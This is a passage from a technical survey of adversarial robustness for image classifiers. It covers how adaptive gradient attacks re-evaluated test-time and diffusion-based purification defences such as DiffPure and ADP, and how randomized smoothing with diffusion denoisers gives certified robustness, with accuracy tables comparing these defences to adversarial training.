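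SOAP's accuracy fell from 51.02% to 3.7% under a different attack. The higher figure came from one-step FGSM images computed on the underlying model. In the SOAP paper's tests, FGSM often did more damage than PGD, a common sign that an attack lacks a good gradient. For each image, SOAP runs five correction steps at each of eleven strengths, then keeps the result with the most consistent outputs. Treating this procedure as if it did nothing gives a poor gradient. Croce and colleagues therefore averaged the classifier's gradients over the intermediate images, so that the attack pushed every stage towards a mistake, and ran the attack for 1,000 steps.

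Unlike the other three, ADP kept a substantial share of its claimed robustness, though less than half. It adds noise to an image and then removes the noise with a generative model, making it a forerunner of diffusion purifiers.

### What a convincing test would include

The most effective attack varied by defence, so Croce and colleagues could not offer a standard test. They recommend starting with attacks transferred from the underlying model and from other robust networks, then comparing the defended and undefended versions under black-box attacks, including one that uses only predicted labels, such as RayS. The anti-adversary layer would have failed that comparison.

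Next, an evaluator should attack the complete defence with exact gradients wherever possible. ADP was originally tested with BPDA, although every step of its purifier was differentiable. When exact gradients fail, the evaluator should try several approximations, including the averaging that worked on SOAP. Finally, the evaluator should design an attack for the specific defence and check that it beats the oblivious attack. If it doesn't, as happened in the original tests of AID-purifier and self-supervised reversal, the attack is most likely badly designed.

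Croce and colleagues still call defences of this kind a promising line of research. A network that adapts to each picture can respond in ways a fixed one can't, and similar methods have already made networks more reliable under natural changes such as blur or bad weather. They also suggest that the extra computation could be an advantage if it forced attackers to use even more. Hedge Defense is an example of how that might work, since an attacker has to run the defence again at every step. But Croce and colleagues want researchers to report any gain in robustness together with the computation it takes.

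The nine defences date from 2020 to 2022 and vary widely in design. They show that high claimed scores were unreliable in that period, but not whether a later design could do better.

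## Purifying images with diffusion models

Of the four retested defences that started from networks with little or no robustness, only ADP showed much robustness under adaptive attack. Like ADP, later purifiers such as DiffPure add noise to an image and then remove it, but they use diffusion models. DiffPure's developers reported higher robust accuracy than adversarial training had reached with networks of the same size. Because these purifiers can be used with an ordinary classifier, they are a direct test of whether adversarial training can be replaced.

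### From energy models to added noise

An energy-based model gives each picture x an energy U(x), which is low for pictures that resemble its training data. Hill, Mitchell and Zhu (2020), in *Stochastic Security*, used one to purify pictures for an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier. Their purifier changes a picture in many small steps:

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ − (τ²/2) · ∇U(xₖ) + τ · zₖ

The middle term lowers the energy, and zₖ is fresh random noise, scaled by the step size τ. Over a long run, the noise gradually removes the attack, while the energy term keeps the image realistic and usually in the same class. Runs of up to 100 steps gave almost no robustness, so Hill and colleagues used 1,500. Clean accuracy fell from 95.3% to 84.1%, and robust accuracy was 54.9% under an attack that combined BPDA and EOT.

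ADP needs far fewer steps. In *Adversarial Purification with Score-based Generative Models*, Yoon, Hwang and Lee (2021) trained a network on clean photographs with added Gaussian noise. The network learned the score, which is the direction to move a noisy picture to recover the original.

At inference, ADP first adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.25, about eight times the usual attack budget of 8/255. The noise is meant to overwhelm the attack and make the image resemble the network's training data. ADP then follows the score for about ten steps. It repeats the procedure with ten different noise draws and averages the classifier's outputs.

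Yoon and colleagues also tested a version without the added noise. It scored 76.87% under BPDA but only 47.6% under SPSA, a black-box attack that estimates gradients from a model's outputs, which suggested that BPDA lacked a good gradient. With the noise, SPSA was no longer the stronger attack, and the lowest score was 69.71%, under 100 steps of BPDA averaged over 15 draws.

The 33.7% that Croce and colleagues measured came from ten attack steps that used the exact gradient instead of BPDA, averaged over 200 draws.

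### How DiffPure works

Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, introduced DiffPure. It first mixes the incoming picture x with Gaussian noise z:

x_noisy = √a · x + √(1 − a) · z, where a = exp(−∫₀ˢ β(u) du)

The function β is the model's noise schedule. The defender chooses s, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much noise to add. For CIFAR-10 with an attack budget of 8/255, Nie and colleagues used s = 0.1. With the standard schedule, a is then about 0.90, so the pixel values shrink to 95% of their size and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.32. Diffusion models usually scale pixel values from −1 to 1, so on a 0 to 1 scale the standard deviation is about 0.16, five times the attack budget.

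The diffusion model then removes the noise in about 100 small steps. In the most common version, each step is

xₜ₋₁ = (xₜ − cₜ · n(xₜ, t)) / √aₜ + σₜ · z

Here n is the network's estimate of the noise in the picture, and the schedule determines cₜ, aₜ and σₜ. Each step subtracts part of the estimated noise and adds a little fresh noise. DiffPure solves a continuous form of this process. The classifier then labels the purified picture. Neither network has trained on adversarial examples.

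The choice of s involves a trade-off, because too little noise leaves the attack in place and too much erases what the picture shows. Nie and colleagues support each half of this with a theorem. The first says that clean and attacked pictures become statistically more alike as noise is added. The second limits how far the purified picture x̂ can be from the clean original x:

‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ ‖attack‖ + √(e^(2γ) − 1) · C₁ + γ · C₂

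C₁ and C₂ don't depend on s, but γ grows with s, so the limit loosens as the defender adds noise. In the experiments, clean accuracy fell steadily as s rose, while robust accuracy rose at first and then fell. The best values of s were between 0.075 and 0.15, depending on the type of attack.

However, the theorems don't show that DiffPure removes attacks. The limit is never smaller than the attack, so it doesn't guarantee that purification brings a picture closer to the original. For a CIFAR-10 picture at s = 0.1, the second term alone is more than seven times the size of the largest possible attack.

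The first theorem proves that the two groups of pictures become more alike, but not that they are nearly identical at s = 0.1. As in the linear example, an attack's contributions add up over 3,072 pixel values while random noise mostly cancels. If an attack changes every value by 8/255, the noisy attacked picture still differs from the noisy clean one by about ten standard deviations of the noise, measured along the attack's direction. The noise alone does not hide this difference, though the denoiser may remove it.

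### DiffPure's reported accuracy

Nie and colleagues tested DiffPure with AutoAttack on 512 images from each dataset, averaging gradients over 20 draws. On CIFAR-10 with an ordinary WideResNet-28-10, DiffPure reached 89.02% clean accuracy and 70.64% robust accuracy. The best adversarially trained network of that size in their comparison reached 65.24% robust accuracy. On ImageNet, with perturbations of up to 4/255, DiffPure's robust accuracy was between 40.93% and 44.39% across three classifiers.

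DiffPure also seemed to resist attacks that adversarial training had not covered. One CIFAR-10 network, adversarially trained against changes of up to 8/255 per pixel value, scored 49.0% against such attacks. It scored 19.2% when the attacker had an ℓ2 budget of 1, and 4.8% under StAdv, which slightly bends a picture instead of changing its colours. DiffPure scored 70.0%, 70.9% and 55.0% on the same three tests. However, these scores, like the 70.64%, depend on a gradient calculation that later tests showed to be inaccurate.

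### Why the gradient is hard to compute

Kang, Song and Li (2023), in *DiffAttack*, describe three obstacles to attacking a diffusion purifier:

- The purifier runs a network with tens of layers up to hundreds of times, so the gradient has to pass through thousands of layers and may vanish or explode on the way.
- Ordinary software stores every intermediate result until it has computed the gradient, so memory use grows with the number of steps. One earlier method ran out of memory before it reached 30 steps.
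- Random noise makes the gradient different on every run.

Many evaluators avoided these problems with BPDA. According to *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025), BPDA assumes that purification brings an attacked picture close to clean data. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) tested a related assumption by mapping how purifiers change clean pictures. Blurring and JPEG compression left them nearly unchanged, so treating these defences as if they did nothing works fairly well. Diffusion purifiers made large, structured changes, which makes BPDA's gradient a poor guide.

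Nie and colleagues knew that BPDA was a weak attack on DiffPure. In their own tests, DiffPure scored 81.40% under BPDA, compared with the 70.64% they reported as their main result. For the main result they used the adjoint method, which finds the gradient by solving a second equation backwards through the purification process. This method needs little memory because it recomputes the intermediate images instead of storing them. The gradient is exact in theory, but in practice it depends on how accurately the software solves the equation.

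### Re-evaluations with better gradients

Lee and Kim computed the gradient directly instead of using the adjoint method. To make this feasible, they attacked a copy of the purifier that removes the same amount of noise in fewer, larger steps, then tested the attacked images on the full purifier. They used PGD with 200 steps and 20 draws per step on 512 CIFAR-10 images. DiffPure's accuracy was 74.38% when this attack used the adjoint method and 46.84% when it used the shortened copy. Under AutoAttack, it was 63.60%.

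They also tested GDMP, which steers the denoising so that the purified picture stays similar to the incoming one. This is meant to preserve the picture's content, but it can preserve the attack as well. The table compares GDMP without steering and with two measures of similarity:

| Steering | Clean accuracy | BPDA | PGD through the shortened copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.70% | 75.23% | 38.44% |
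| Mean squared error | 89.96% | 75.59% | 24.06% |
| Structural similarity (SSIM) | 93.75% | 74.02% | 6.88% |

A developer who relied on BPDA would have chosen the last version because it has the best clean accuracy and seems to lose almost no robustness, but it has hardly any robustness under the stronger attack.

Kang and colleagues solved the memory problem differently. Their attack, also called DiffAttack, saves only the picture after each step, then recomputes one step at a time while passing the gradient back. To help with vanishing gradients, it adds a second goal to the usual one of raising the classifier's loss:

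maximize L_classifier + λ · E[w(t) · d(xₜ, x′ₜ)]

Here xₜ is the picture at noise level t as noise is added, x′ₜ is the picture at the same level as noise is removed, and d is the distance between them. The weight w(t) can differ between levels. Increasing these distances makes the purifier reconstruct the wrong image and gives the attack a useful signal partway through the process instead of only at the end.

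The next table compares DiffPure's original scores with those under DiffAttack. The last column shows the best score among the adversarially trained networks that Nie and colleagues compared with each classifier. Budgets are 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet.

| Classifier | DiffPure, original | DiffPure, DiffAttack | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 70.64% | 46.88% | 65.24% |
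| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-70-16 | 71.29% | 45.31% | 68.56% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 40.93% | 28.13% | 37.89% |
| ImageNet, WideResNet-50-2 | 44.39% | 31.25% | 39.25% |
| ImageNet, DeiT-S | 43.18% | 32.81% | 35.50% |

DiffPure led in every row before the retest and trailed in all of them afterward. The DiffAttack scores are all multiples of 1/64, which suggests a small test set, so each score may be off by several points. The gap on DeiT-S is too small to mean much.

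On CIFAR-10, though, other researchers got nearly the same result with different methods. *ADBM* reports 45.83% for DiffPure under PGD with the full gradient. DiffPure's accuracy under this kind of attack is therefore probably about 46%, and most of the 24-point drop probably came from a bad gradient in the original test.

All three attacks average gradients over random draws. Wang, Fu and colleagues argued in *DiffHammer* (2024) that this averaging can weaken an attack. Suppose one perturbation fools the purifier on half of its draws and a very different one fools it on the other half. The average gradient then points somewhere between the two and may lead to a perturbation that fails on both halves.

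DiffHammer instead looks for the largest group of draws that a single perturbation could defeat, and gives those draws more weight. On CIFAR-10 at the smaller budget of 4/255, it lowered DiffPure's average accuracy to 66.62%, compared with 69.80% for ordinary PGD. It came close to its best result in 26 steps, while PGD took 125. The drop in accuracy beyond PGD's is modest, so averaging doesn't seem to have hidden another weakness as large as the one the adjoint method hid.

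### Attacks without a fixed limit per pixel

*DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) also attributes DiffPure's high scores to inaccurate gradients and to tests that purify each attacked picture only once. It introduces an attack that makes smooth, gradual changes across a picture instead of fine-grained ones. The attack limits how different the altered picture should look to a person, with no fixed limit on the change to each pixel value. Smooth changes resemble the natural content of photographs, so a denoiser has trouble removing them.

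*TARO* (2026) ran this attack on a version of DiffPure with a newer diffusion model. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 0.0% for both this version and a purifier that removes all the noise in one step. These results weaken the case that diffusion purifiers resist any kind of attack. They don't show how the purifiers compare with adversarial training at 8/255, since the attack uses a different limit and an adversarially trained network might also do badly against it.

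*TARO* proposes a purifier that optimizes each picture using a diffusion model. It stayed substantially more robust under the same attack, and it also resisted pictures that had been altered to fool DiffPure. But its developers ran these tests themselves, and DiffPure also looked strong until other researchers attacked it.

### One run, a vote or several attempts

With a randomized purifier, a classifier can label the same attacked image correctly on one run and wrongly on the next, so its robust accuracy depends on how the evaluator counts such images.

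If the defence classifies an image correctly on 80% of runs, a single-run test has an 80% chance of counting that image as robust. A majority vote over 150 runs will almost always be correct, but the chance that ten single runs are all correct is only about 11%.

Hill and colleagues argue for averaging over many runs. They found many pictures whose label varied when they averaged about ten runs but was consistently correct when they averaged about 150. They therefore consider a single wrong answer bad luck, not a successful attack. In their view, the real classifier is the average over all possible runs, and an attack succeeds only if it makes that average wrong.

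However, voting helps only with images that are usually classified correctly after purification. If an attack produces the same wrong label on 60% of runs, a vote over many runs will almost always be wrong. Lee and Kim found that averaging 40 runs raised one diffusion purifier's clean accuracy by 8.17 points but left its robust accuracy about the same. Voting also multiplies the computation. With Hill and colleagues' purifier, 150 runs would take 225,000 steps for one prediction.

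Wang and colleagues count repeated attempts instead, because an attacker who is trying to get past a login check, for example, may need to succeed only once. These are their results for DiffPure at 4/255:

| Attack | Average accuracy per run | Correct on every run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.98% | 76.56% |
| BPDA | 76.27% | 40.82% |
| PGD | 69.80% | 41.02% |
| DiffHammer | 66.62% | 35.16% |

Even without an attack, DiffPure misclassified almost a quarter of the pictures at least once over repeated runs. With perturbations of 8/255, it misclassified 46.3% of attacked pictures on some runs but not others. Testing each picture only once overstated its robustness against ten attempts by 17.9 points.

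The right way of counting depends on how a developer uses the defence. A service that purifies each picture once and lets people resubmit freely should use the last column. One that averages many runs should be tested on the average, and the extra computation should be counted too. An adversarially trained network gives the same answer every time, so it gets the same score under all three ways of counting.

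### Why purification helps at all

DiffPure's 46% is still far above the 0% of an ordinary network. Several results are evidence against the obvious explanation, that the diffusion model removes the attack and restores the clean picture.

Liu and colleagues tested this by giving the attacker the random draws that the purifier would use. A real attacker is unlikely to have this information, but a purifier that removes adversarial perturbations should work even against an attacker who does, whereas one that relies mainly on unpredictability should fail. Liu and colleagues concluded that diffusion purifiers use randomness to avoid the most effective attack directions and cannot remove adversarial perturbations. Adversarially trained networks behave differently because they have no randomness to rely on.

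*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* reaches a similar conclusion by mapping how purifiers respond to small changes. Purification seldom restored the clean original. More often it smoothed the attack into a consistent change in one direction, which weakened it without removing it.

Kassis and colleagues argue in *DiffBreak* that an attack on the whole system mostly acts on the diffusion model rather than on the classifier. The attacked purifier then produces adversarial images that fool the classifier. If that's right, putting a purifier in front of a classifier gives the attacker a second vulnerable network.

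Some of the apparent benefit of randomness came from its effect on the gradient calculation. The purifier adds noise at the start and a little more at each denoising step. When Nie and colleagues left out the later noise, robust accuracy fell from 70.64% to 39.86%. Using the full gradient, *ADBM* reports a much smaller difference, with 45.83% for the usual sampler and 41.21% for DDIM, a sampler that adds little or no noise during denoising. The two papers used different attacks, but their scores without the later noise are close, so most of the 31-point gap that Nie and colleagues found was probably due to poor gradients for the noisier version.

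The noise added at the start seems to matter more. *ADBM* found that as the purifier added more noise, robustness kept rising while clean accuracy kept falling. Lee and Kim saw the same pattern up to a point, after which robustness fell too. One would expect this if the noise protects the classifier by hiding details that the attack depends on, along with some that the classifier needs.

### Purifiers trained on adversarial examples

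If the diffusion model is a weak point, one remedy is to train it on attacked images. Liu and colleagues do this with adversarial denoising diffusion training (ADDT), which mixes adversarial perturbations into the Gaussian noise that the model learns to remove. ADDT first reshapes the perturbations to be more like Gaussian noise so that they fit the usual training method. Liu and colleagues report that ADDT made several kinds of diffusion purifier more robust, on several datasets and under different attacks.

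ADBM (adversarial diffusion bridge model) instead learns a path from a noisy attacked image back to the clean one. AToP (adversarial training on purification) also trains a purifier on adversarial examples.

One objection is that these methods only move adversarial training to another network. The objection is correct that they don't replace it, because a developer still has to generate attacks and train part of the defended system to resist them.

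Moving adversarial training from the classifier to the purifier could still be useful. A developer may be unable to retrain a classifier, or may want to keep its accuracy on pictures that don't go through the purifier. But the purifier could become more dependent on particular attacks, since its training now includes examples of them. It would also still need a lot of computation at inference, and would add some of the training computation that purification was supposed to avoid.

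The objection doesn't apply to DiffPure or ADP, because their generative models were trained only on clean images with random noise added. The robustness the two purifiers kept under adaptive attack therefore required no adversarial training.

### Comparison with adversarial training

Lee and Kim also designed a stronger purifier without adversarial training. It purifies each image eight times in a row, with little noise in the first rounds and more in the last two, and averages ten such runs. The table compares it with other methods on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, all using a WideResNet-28-10 classifier. The purifiers were tested against PGD with EOT and the adversarially trained network against AutoAttack, because each was the stronger attack on that type of defense.

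| Defence | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ADP | 85.66% | 33.48% |
| DiffPure | 90.07% | 46.84% |
| Lee and Kim's purifier | 90.16% | 55.82% |
| Adversarial training (2021) | 87.51% | 63.38% |

The best purifier in the table is 7.6 points behind adversarial training, and 11.9 points behind the 67.73% that newer adversarial training reaches with a network of this size. A larger classifier raised the purifier's score only slightly, to 56.88%. DiffPure and Lee and Kim's purifier had somewhat better clean accuracy than the adversarially trained network, while ADP's was slightly worse. All three lose clean accuracy compared with an ordinary WideResNet-28-10, which scores about 95%. On SVHN, the gap between purification and adversarial training was wider, with 49.65% for Lee and Kim's purifier and 60.90% for adversarial training.

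A purifier beat adversarial training only on ImageNet. With ResNet-50 at 4/255, Lee and Kim's purifier had a robust accuracy of 42.15%, compared with 39.11% for the best adversarially trained network in their comparison. The purifier's clean accuracy was also almost seven points higher. But they ran only 20 attack steps on ImageNet, compared with 200 on CIFAR-10. DiffPure scored 38.71% in the same test, about ten points more than it did under DiffAttack. A similar drop would put Lee and Kim's purifier well behind adversarial training.

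Lee and Kim found that purifying images for an adversarially trained classifier made it less robust. Nie and colleagues had reported the opposite, but Lee and Kim used better gradients in their attacks. One adversarially trained network scored 69.03% alone, 58.24% behind a diffusion purifier and 52.97% when the purifier used twice as many noise steps. Another fell from 55.32% to 54.02% and then 51.52%. The purifier may replace details that the robust classifier could have used, and it gives the attacker another network to exploit.

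### Computation at inference

Nie and colleagues acknowledge that DiffPure is too slow for real-time use. At s = 0.1, it runs the diffusion model about 100 times per image. Lee and Kim's purifier takes 470 denoising steps in each of its ten runs, or 4,700 in all. ADP needs about 200 passes through its score network, which explains most of its 176-fold slowdown in the retest.

If one denoising step took as much computation as one ordinary prediction, DiffPure would use about 100 times as much computation as the classifier alone, and Lee and Kim's purifier about 4,700 times as much. By the earlier rough estimate, the adversarial part of the record CIFAR-10 training run took as much computation as 12 billion predictions, which Lee and Kim's purifier would use after about 2.5 million images.

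The same slowness makes these defences hard to test. An attack on DiffPure with 200 steps and 20 draws per step needs 400,000 denoising steps for each image, and the gradient must pass back through all of them. Most of the evaluations therefore used a few hundred images or fewer, or attacked a shortened copy of the defence. A diffusion denoiser can also come with a provable guarantee, which doesn't depend on how well anyone attacks it.

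## Denoising with a provable guarantee

Every score for DiffPure depends on how strong the attack was. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, avoided this dependence by proving a minimum accuracy instead of measuring accuracy under particular attacks. They put a publicly available diffusion model in front of a publicly available classifier and retrained neither. On a sample of 1,000 ImageNet images, they certified that the combination classifies 71.1% correctly whatever an attacker does within an ℓ2 distance of 0.5. This is the strongest case for doing without adversarial training, although the guarantee covers much smaller changes than the usual budgets allow.

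### From a vote to a guarantee

The proof relies on randomized smoothing, in the form that Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) gave it in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. For each incoming picture, the defender does this:

1. Make many copies and add fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each.
2. Classify every noisy copy.
3. Take the label with the most votes as the prediction.
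4. From the vote count, compute a lower bound p on the probability that a new noisy copy would get this label.
5. If p is above one half, compute the certified radius.

The formula for the radius is

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse function. If σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, then Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and R is about 0.64, so no change with an ℓ2 length below 0.64 can alter the winning label. More noise increases R for a given p but makes the copies harder to classify, which lowers p.

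The bound in step 4 accounts for sampling error. Cohen and colleagues used 100 copies to pick the label and another 100,000 to estimate p, with a confidence bound that is too high at most 0.1% of the time. If 90.3% of the 100,000 copies get the label "frog", the estimate of p is about 90.0%.

The guarantee holds because an attacker who changes the picture by δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. The old and new clouds overlap, which limits how many votes can change. Cohen and colleagues worked out the worst case. Among all classifiers that call at least a share p of the original cloud a frog, the one that loses the most votes is a linear classifier whose boundary is at right angles to δ. Even that classifier still gives "frog" a share of

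Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ )

In the example, a change of length 0.3 leaves "frog" with at least 75% of the votes, and a change of length 0.64 leaves it with half.

No adaptive attack can succeed within the radius, because the argument covers every possible δ, including one that an attacker finds with exact gradients and unlimited computation. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) points out that the certificate depends only on p, so it applies to any classifier without modification. The attacker may know everything except the noise, which the defender draws after receiving the picture. The remaining risk is statistical, since each certificate has at most a 0.1% chance of giving a radius that is too large.

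Certified accuracy at radius r is the share of test images that the defence classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least r. It is a lower bound on robust accuracy.

The number of copies limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies agree, the defender can only conclude that p is at least 0.99993, which gives a radius of 3.8σ. With 10,000 copies the limit is 3.2σ.

A defender who only wants a label can use far fewer copies. Cohen and colleagues classified ImageNet pictures in 0.15 seconds each with 100 copies, compared with 110 seconds for a certificate. If the vote is too close, their procedure returns no label, which happened on 12% of clean pictures with 100 copies and 1% with 10,000. An attacker's change just inside the certified radius can't make another label win, but it can bring the vote so close to a tie that the defence often returns no label.

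### Adding a denoiser

The theorem holds for any classifier, but an ordinary one hasn't been trained on heavily noisy pictures and misclassifies most of them, so its p is too low for a useful radius. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained their classifiers on noisy pictures. *Denoised Smoothing* (2020) instead kept the ordinary classifier and put a specially trained denoiser in front of it. The denoiser and classifier together count as one classifier, so the proof still applies.

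Carlini and colleagues replaced the special denoiser with a diffusion model. As in DiffPure, the model expects a picture scaled by √a plus noise with variance 1 − a, so they look for the point in its schedule where

σ² = (1 − a)/a

with σ measured on the model's own pixel scale. They multiply the noisy copy by √a and run the model once. Diffusion models normally remove noise over many small steps, as DiffPure does, but at every step they also estimate the finished picture. Carlini and colleagues take the first of these estimates and pass it to the classifier.

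Denoising in one step is much faster than in a hundred, and it also gave more accurate labels than the usual many-step process, which adds fresh noise at each step and fills in convincing details that were not in the original. The one-step picture is blurry but usually shows the right object. A many-step sampler that adds no noise was even more accurate. For a vision transformer on CIFAR-10 at σ = 1.0, it raised accuracy on denoised pictures from 50.8% to 54.0%, but it ran the diffusion model 35 times per copy.

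Even a single denoising step can produce the wrong content when the noise is strong. *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness* (2024) uses the classifier's confidence to identify denoised images that no longer show the original object, and leaves them out when fine-tuning the classifier.

### Certified accuracy and its price

Carlini and colleagues tested three noise levels and reported the best one for each radius. Clean accuracy in this table is for the same noise level:

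| Test set | Radius (ℓ2) | σ | Certified accuracy | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.5 | 0.25 | 71.1% | 82.8% |
| ImageNet | 1.0 | 0.5 | 54.3% | 77.1% |
| ImageNet | 1.5 | 0.5 | 38.1% | 77.1% |
| ImageNet | 2.0 | 1.0 | 29.5% | 60.0% |
| ImageNet | 3.0 | 1.0 | 13.1% | 60.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 76.7% | 88.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 63.0% | 88.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 45.3% | 88.1% |
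| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 32.1% | 77.0% |

Without the defence, the classifiers score 88.6% on ImageNet and 97.9% on CIFAR-10. The lowest noise level lowers clean accuracy by about six points on ImageNet and ten on CIFAR-10, and the highest lowers it by 29 and 48 points. A developer has to choose one level in advance, so no single version of the defence achieves all the scores in the table.

Strong denoising also harms tasks other than classification. In *Beyond Classification*, Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues (2025) ran clean pictures through a diffusion denoiser before giving them to DINOv2, a general-purpose vision model. When the noise was strong, classification, segmentation and image retrieval got 14% to 33% worse, and depth estimation errors rose by up to 57%.

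Each certificate required 10,000 noisy copies of the picture on ImageNet and 100,000 on CIFAR-10. At the reported speed of 825 copies per second, certifying one CIFAR-10 picture takes about two minutes on an A100, a data-centre GPU. If each copy took as much computation as one prediction by the record adversarially trained network, certifying about 120,000 pictures would take as much computation as the adversarial part of that network's training.

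SmoothAdv, a method from 2019, allows a direct comparison with adversarial training because it attacks the smoothed classifier during training and its certificates use the same theorem. On CIFAR-10, with extra training data for both methods, SmoothAdv's certified accuracy was 74.9%, 63.4%, 51.9% and 39.6% at the four radii in the table. Carlini and colleagues' classifier scored slightly higher at 0.25, about the same at 0.5 and about seven points lower at 0.75 and 1.0. Fine-tuning it on denoised images, without attacks, raised its score at 0.5 to 65.5%, above SmoothAdv's, but it still scored lower at the larger radii.

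Their lead on ImageNet was wider, with 71.1% at radius 0.5 against 56.0% for SmoothAdv. Part of this lead must come from the classifier, a transformer with 305 million parameters trained on additional images. In *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025) reran the method with a classifier that scores 81.35% on clean images, and they certified 61.0%.

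### Results from 2025 and 2026

Lei and colleagues trained one network to replace both the denoiser and the classifier, without using adversarial examples. The network first learns to give similar internal representations to versions of a picture with slightly different amounts of noise, and then learns the labels from noisy pictures. A smaller version of the network certified an ImageNet picture in six seconds using 10,000 noisy copies, while the method of Carlini and colleagues took almost four minutes on the same hardware.

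*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) uses a second network to choose the noise level for each image. This choice needs its own certificate, because an attacker could otherwise change the noise level instead of the label. The method also does not use adversarial training.

*Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) reports the highest ImageNet scores of the three, and it does use adversarial training. Its attack changes the random noise instead of the picture. The attack takes a gradient step towards noise that the denoiser handles badly, so that the denoised picture misleads the classifier. The classifier then trains on that picture.

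| Method | Adversarial training | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues | No | 71.1% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 29.5% |
| Lei and colleagues | No | 64.0% | 51.2% | 40.0% | 32.6% |
| Sun and colleagues | No | 60.6% | 48.0% | 33.6% | 17.0% |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues | Yes | 74% | 64% | 56% | 40% |

Hedayatnia and colleagues certified only 100 ImageNet images, so their 74% has a standard error of more than four points and is not clearly better than the 71.1% from 2022. Their lead at radius 1.5 is too large to be due to chance. Sun and colleagues' scores look low partly because they used one system for all four scores, while Carlini and colleagues could change the noise level from one radius to another.

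A guarantee can also come from the network's design. In *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026), every layer limits how much its output can change when its input changes, so one ordinary prediction is enough to calculate a safe radius. The method uses no noise or votes, and its guarantee has no failure probability. But it requires a specially built and trained network, so a developer can't add it to an existing classifier. On ImageNet it certified 22.4% at radius 1.0, with 41.0% clean accuracy, which is well below every method in the table.

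*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) keeps smoothing but replaces the noisy copies with a calculation based on one forward pass through the network. The method estimates how noise would spread the network's outputs and draws its random samples from that estimate. The paper reports certificates up to 494 times faster on small devices. But the calculation treats the network as roughly linear around each picture. The method's confidence bound covers the sampling error but not the error in that approximation, so the guarantee seems weaker than the one Cohen and colleagues proved.

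### What an ℓ2 radius means for each pixel value

Most scores in the earlier sections are for attackers who may change every pixel value by up to 8/255. If an attacker changes all n values by ε, the ℓ2 length of the change is ε√n. A certificate with radius R therefore covers every such attack only up to

ε = R/√n

| | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Number of pixel values | 3,072 | 150,528 |
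| Budget that a radius of 0.5 covers | 2.3/255 | 0.33/255 |
| Usual budget | 8/255 | 4/255 |
| Radius needed to cover the usual budget | 1.74 | 6.09 |

So the 71.1% on ImageNet is a guarantee against changes of a third of one brightness step per value, about a twelfth of the usual budget. Neither kind of budget contains the other, though, because an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 also allows some changes that a limit of 8/255 forbids, such as changing 100 values by almost 13/255 each.

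This is one reason not to compare a certified accuracy of 63.0% at radius 0.5 with a robust accuracy of 73.71% at 8/255. Another is that the first is a proven minimum, while the second is the lowest accuracy that attacks have produced so far. The smoothed classifier may resist many attacks outside its certified radius, but the proof doesn't cover them.

A certificate does cover 8/255, though, if its radius is at least 1.74. Sun and colleagues reran the method of Carlini and colleagues on CIFAR-10 at σ = 1.0 and certified 7.32% at radius 1.75. Clean accuracy was 47.98%, and robust accuracy can't exceed that, so the true robust accuracy at 8/255 is between about 7% and 48%, apart from statistical error. Even the top of that range is well below the 67.73% that adversarial training reaches with a mid-sized network.

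Less noise allows higher clean accuracy, which was 86.61% at σ = 0.25, but the certificates then end at a radius of about 0.8. Evaluators would have to use attacks to estimate robustness at 8/255, with the same difficulties they had with DiffPure. On ImageNet, no certificate in this section comes near the required radius of 6.09, because even at σ = 1.0, the largest radius that can be certified with 10,000 copies is 3.2.

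Attacks outside the radius can severely reduce accuracy. Belousov and colleagues attacked DINOv2 with a budget of 3/255, which allows a perturbation of length 4.6 on ImageNet-sized pictures. A denoiser with weak noise hardly affected clean accuracy, but one attack that ignored the denoiser still cut classification accuracy to 2.2%. Strong noise stopped the attacks they tried but reduced clean performance, as described above.

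### Is training on noise a form of robustness training?

Carlini and colleagues call this robustness "free", but their denoiser had to be trained to remove noise. Lin and colleagues argue that although smoothing works for any classifier in theory, in practice it needs one trained on noisy images, so it isn't really an addition to a finished model. In their tests, certified accuracy dropped sharply without such training.

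Carlini and colleagues' experiments support part of this objection. They trained several diffusion models on different amounts of noise and used each to clean up CIFAR-10 pictures for the same classifier. With noise of σ = 0.5, the classifier's accuracy was 72.3% when the standard diffusion model cleaned the pictures and 16.2% when a model trained only on σ = 0.25 did. The ability to handle noise therefore comes from training on the right amounts of it.

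But training on Gaussian noise is not adversarial training. It doesn't require running an attack for each batch, and the noise doesn't depend on the network's weights, so each training step takes about as much computation as an ordinary one. Noise training also gives little protection by itself, as Goodfellow and colleagues found with handwritten digits. In smoothing, the vote over many noisy copies turns resistance to random noise into resistance to changes chosen by an attacker.

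The developers of the diffusion models had trained them to generate pictures, not to defend classifiers. A classifier's developer can skip the noise training by downloading a suitable diffusion model. If none exists, as may be the case for an unusual kind of medical scan, the developer has to train one.

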